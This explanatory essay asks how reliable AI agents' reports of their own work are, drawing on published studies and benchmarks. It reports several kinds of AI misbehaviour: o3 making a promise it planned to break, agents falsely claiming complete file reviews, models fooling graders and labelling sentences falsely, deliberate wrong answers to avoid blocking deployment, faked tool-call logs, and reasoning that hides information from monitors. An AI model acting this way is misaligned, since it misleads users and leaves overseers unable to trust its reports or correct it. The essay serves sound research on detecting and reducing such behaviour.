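| Kind of report | Example | What could check it |
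|---|---|---|
| Effect | "The duplicate order is cancelled" | The order's status in the database |
| Action | "I cancelled it" | The harness's log of calls, and the order's status before the call |
| Intention | "I meant to cancel only the duplicate" | Plans the agent wrote before the call, and what it did next |
| Reason | "I cancelled it because she asked me to" | Repeated runs in which she does not ask |

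An agent's intentions are harder to check than its actions and their effects, which leave evidence outside the agent. Often the only evidence of an intention is the agent's own text. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although keeping the promise would stop it from completing the task. In one run, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would make the promise and then call the tool. It did both and didn't tell the user. Only the reasoning shows that the promise was false when the model made it, because a log of its messages and tool calls would look the same if the model had changed its mind later.

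Written reasoning may be becoming a weaker check. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Part of that drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less to a monitor. However, OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that pushed it to, and its other alignment tests also favour Astra.

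An agent can also be wrong about its reasons without hiding anything, like the model that tried to explain why "bread" had come to mind. The best check is to change the supposed reason and see whether the behaviour changes. If an agent says it skipped some tests because they were slow, a developer can speed them up and run the task again several times.

Højmark and colleagues similarly changed a model's beliefs about its grader, the program that scores its work, by training two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The first copy broke its promise in 87% of runs and the second in 9%. With a version from earlier in o3's training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

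If the second copy had explained that it kept its promise because honesty matters, it would have left out much of the cause. But the method shows what influences a model in general, not why it acted in a particular run. The documents also described situations similar to the test, which may have made the effect larger. Still, asking the model would be a poor substitute. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a model decided to side with users over graders because it thought graders would reward that answer.

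### What a claim of completion is worth

OverclaimBench, the test in which agents reviewed collections of files, gives enough data to estimate how much a claim of completion should raise a reader's confidence. Of its 1,140 runs, 366 opened every file and 409 falsely claimed to have done so. Smyth and colleagues did not report how many of the 366 complete reviews also claimed to be complete. If that share is *c*, then

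P(complete | claim) = 366c / (366c + 409)

If every complete review made the claim, *c* is 1 and the claim is true 47% of the time, the highest possible value. If 80% made it, the claim is true 42% of the time. If only 53% did, the claim is true 32% of the time, which is also the share of all runs that were complete, so the reader would learn nothing from the claim.

These figures are generous, because a file counted as opened if the agent read a single line of it. In about 220 runs (19.3%), the agent read every line that could be traced to a particular file. If "complete" means reading all of those lines, at most 220 of the 629 claims of completeness (35%) were true.

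The 47% does not apply to other tasks, because it depends on both how often agents finish the work and how honest they are when they don't. The same calculation gives very different limits for the reviews with subagents, the reviews without them, and the customer-service runs.

| Setting | Runs that completed the task | False claims of completion | Highest possible share of true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
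| File reviews, main test | 366 | 409 | 47% |
| File reviews, subagents prohibited | 258 | 207 | 55% |
| File reviews, subagents required | 405 | 98 | 81% |
| Customer service | 8,146 | 616 | 93% |

Suppose an agent finishes 95% of its ordinary tasks and always says so, but also claims success in 53% of its failures, as the OverclaimBench agents did in their incomplete file reviews. About 97% of its claims of success would be true because it fails less often than those agents, even though it is no more honest about its failures.

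How often agents make false claims may depend on the task, since agents given simpler collections of files did not reliably overclaim. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* likewise reports that AI systems oversell their work mostly on larger and more difficult tasks, though this is based on one researcher's experience, not on measurement. A user therefore has most reason to doubt an agent's claim that it has finished when the job is long and tedious, which is also when checking takes the most effort.

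### How training can reward a false report

In April 2025, the research group Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3. Smyth and colleagues cite it as evidence that models claim actions they never took. OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training that rewards whatever the grader accepts will favour fooling it. Graders also often give one score to an entire run, so training on a high-scoring run can reinforce everything in it, including a false statement that the model had tested its code.

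Smyth and colleagues suggest that models could also learn to overclaim from graders that never accept a false report. If the training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported, a model that had learned to report completion whether or not it had done the work would have scored just as well as an accurate one. The difference would appear later, on a task the model did not finish. Better graders would stop false reports from being rewarded, but solving this second problem also requires training tasks that models often leave unfinished. Nobody has yet shown how much either problem contributes to overclaiming.

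OpenAI tried to fix this by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. It then tested GPT-5 on questions about images, with the images removed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, 4.8% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 2.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 differed from o3 in other ways too, so the new training may not explain the whole improvement.

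The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after this change. In the September 2026 results, they misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, and in 48.4% of those reviews they explicitly claimed that the review was complete. Learning to admit that a task is impossible evidently did not make them reliable at admitting that they had stopped early. This doesn't show that the training failed, because the two situations differ. A missing image makes a task impossible, and the model only has to notice that it is missing, whereas the agents in OverclaimBench could have finished their reviews but left some files unopened. OverclaimBench also did not test o3, so nobody knows whether the GPT-5.6 models did better than o3 would have.

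### When admissions depend on chance

Whether a model keeps admitting its failures can also depend on chance differences between training runs. Feng and colleagues used the same procedure 20 times to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the arithmetic puzzles. The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

Tiny differences in training changed how often models admitted their failures. When the researchers changed only how they split each batch of training data for processing, which affects how the computer rounds numbers, admission rates ranged from 19% to 85%. They also took a model halfway through training and finished training it ten times, with different random choices each time. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the ten resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

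The reward did not depend on admissions, so it did little to keep them stable. The harmless phrase "Thanks for the question" varied in the same way when no rule determined its use. When the researchers taught the models to use it after one marker and omit it after another, 19 of 20 still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

To preserve the admissions of failure, Feng and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. The penalty reduced the standard deviation of the admission rate between runs from 19 to 9 percentage points, but the models solved fewer puzzles. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of failures falsely reported as successes fell from 27% to 14%, and puzzle-solving improved slightly. These models are much smaller than current agents, and smaller tests of some other model families found no large variation.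 Still, the results are a reason for developers to retest honesty whenever they retrain a model, even if its other scores have not changed.

### A separate reward for confessing

Another approach is to reward honesty separately from the work. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 answers the user and is then asked for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes anything it was unsure about. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the score for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore earn a reward for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

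This judge can make mistakes too, but Barak and colleagues argue that lying to it is usually harder than telling the truth. If the judge accepts false confessions half the time, honesty is the better strategy as long as it accepts true ones more often. Checking one admitted fault is also easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

In one experiment, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge that scored it was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge often believed these labels. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

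In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That appears to be a share of all answers, so if the model misbehaved in a fifth of them, 22% of its misbehaviour would have gone unconfessed. The tests tempted the model to misbehave in its answer, not to lie in its confession. Some of the improvement from training may therefore reflect more thorough reports rather than more honest ones.

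OpenAI found that when the model failed to confess, the cause was almost always genuine confusion, such as not realizing that it had made a mistake. This is to be expected, because rewarding honesty can make a model report what it believes but can't give it evidence it lacks. CR, who was convinced that she had moved her paralysed arm, could have reported this honestly and still been wrong.

A confession can also describe an action accurately but leave out the reason for it. Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after training, and on most tests the trained model admitted its bad behaviour more clearly. Its confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which it was told that a high score would prevent its deployment and sometimes answered questions wrongly on purpose. In most of the cases counted as failures to confess, it admitted giving wrong answers but not that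 it did so to keep its score down.

### When a subagent says it is done

If a woman asks her husband to post a letter and he says he did, she can later say "He told me he posted it". Unless she checks, his word is her only evidence that the letter is in the box. A main agent is in the same position when a subagent reports that it has finished, because it has seen only the report and not the work. If it then tells the user "I reviewed all the files", it presents the subagent's report as a claim about its own actions.

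In the experiment that required or prohibited subagents, delegation changed how agents misled their users. Among incomplete reviews, the share with explicit false claims fell from about 61% to 50% with delegation, but the share that didn't mention the gap rose from 20% to 44%, and the share that admitted it fell from 19% to 6%. Even if main agents often didn't know which files their subagents had skipped, they could have said that they hadn't checked.

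When an agent summarizes its subagents' reports in one confident sentence, the user also can't see how many separate claims that sentence rests on. If ten subagents each report "done", and each report is independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

The harness can reduce the problem by attaching to each subagent's report a log of the files that subagent opened. The main agent could then write "The subagents reported that they had finished, and their logs show that they opened 97 of the 100 files". If the main agent has only the reports, it should say who told it and that it has not checked.

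### Do logs make self-reports unnecessary?

Asking an agent what it did seems pointless if a harness records every call. OverclaimBench supports this view, because its tool records showed that agents had given misleading accounts.

One reply is that logs are too long to read. A user who hands over 221 files because she has no time to read them won't read the transcript of the review either. Software can read it for her, and OpenAI now runs automatic monitors on all tool-using work that customers do with GPT-6 Astra. But a monitor needs a specific target, and the AI judges did poorly when they searched complete customer-service runs for false successes. If the agent honestly admits "I did not open the last two folders", the user knows where to look and can check in seconds.

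Logs can also be false if agents can tamper with them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of altering them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. But an agent that fakes its logs is no more likely to report its actions honestly.

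Logs don't record an agent's intentions. If an agent cancels two orders, the log shows two successful calls but not whether the agent meant to cancel both. The customer can have the second order restored either way, but the developer needs to know why it was cancelled, because an agent that mixed up two order numbers needs a different fix from one that misunderstood which orders it was allowed to cancel. The agent's explanation may be the quickest clue to the cause, but the developer should test it by giving the agent similar orders to handle before relying on it.
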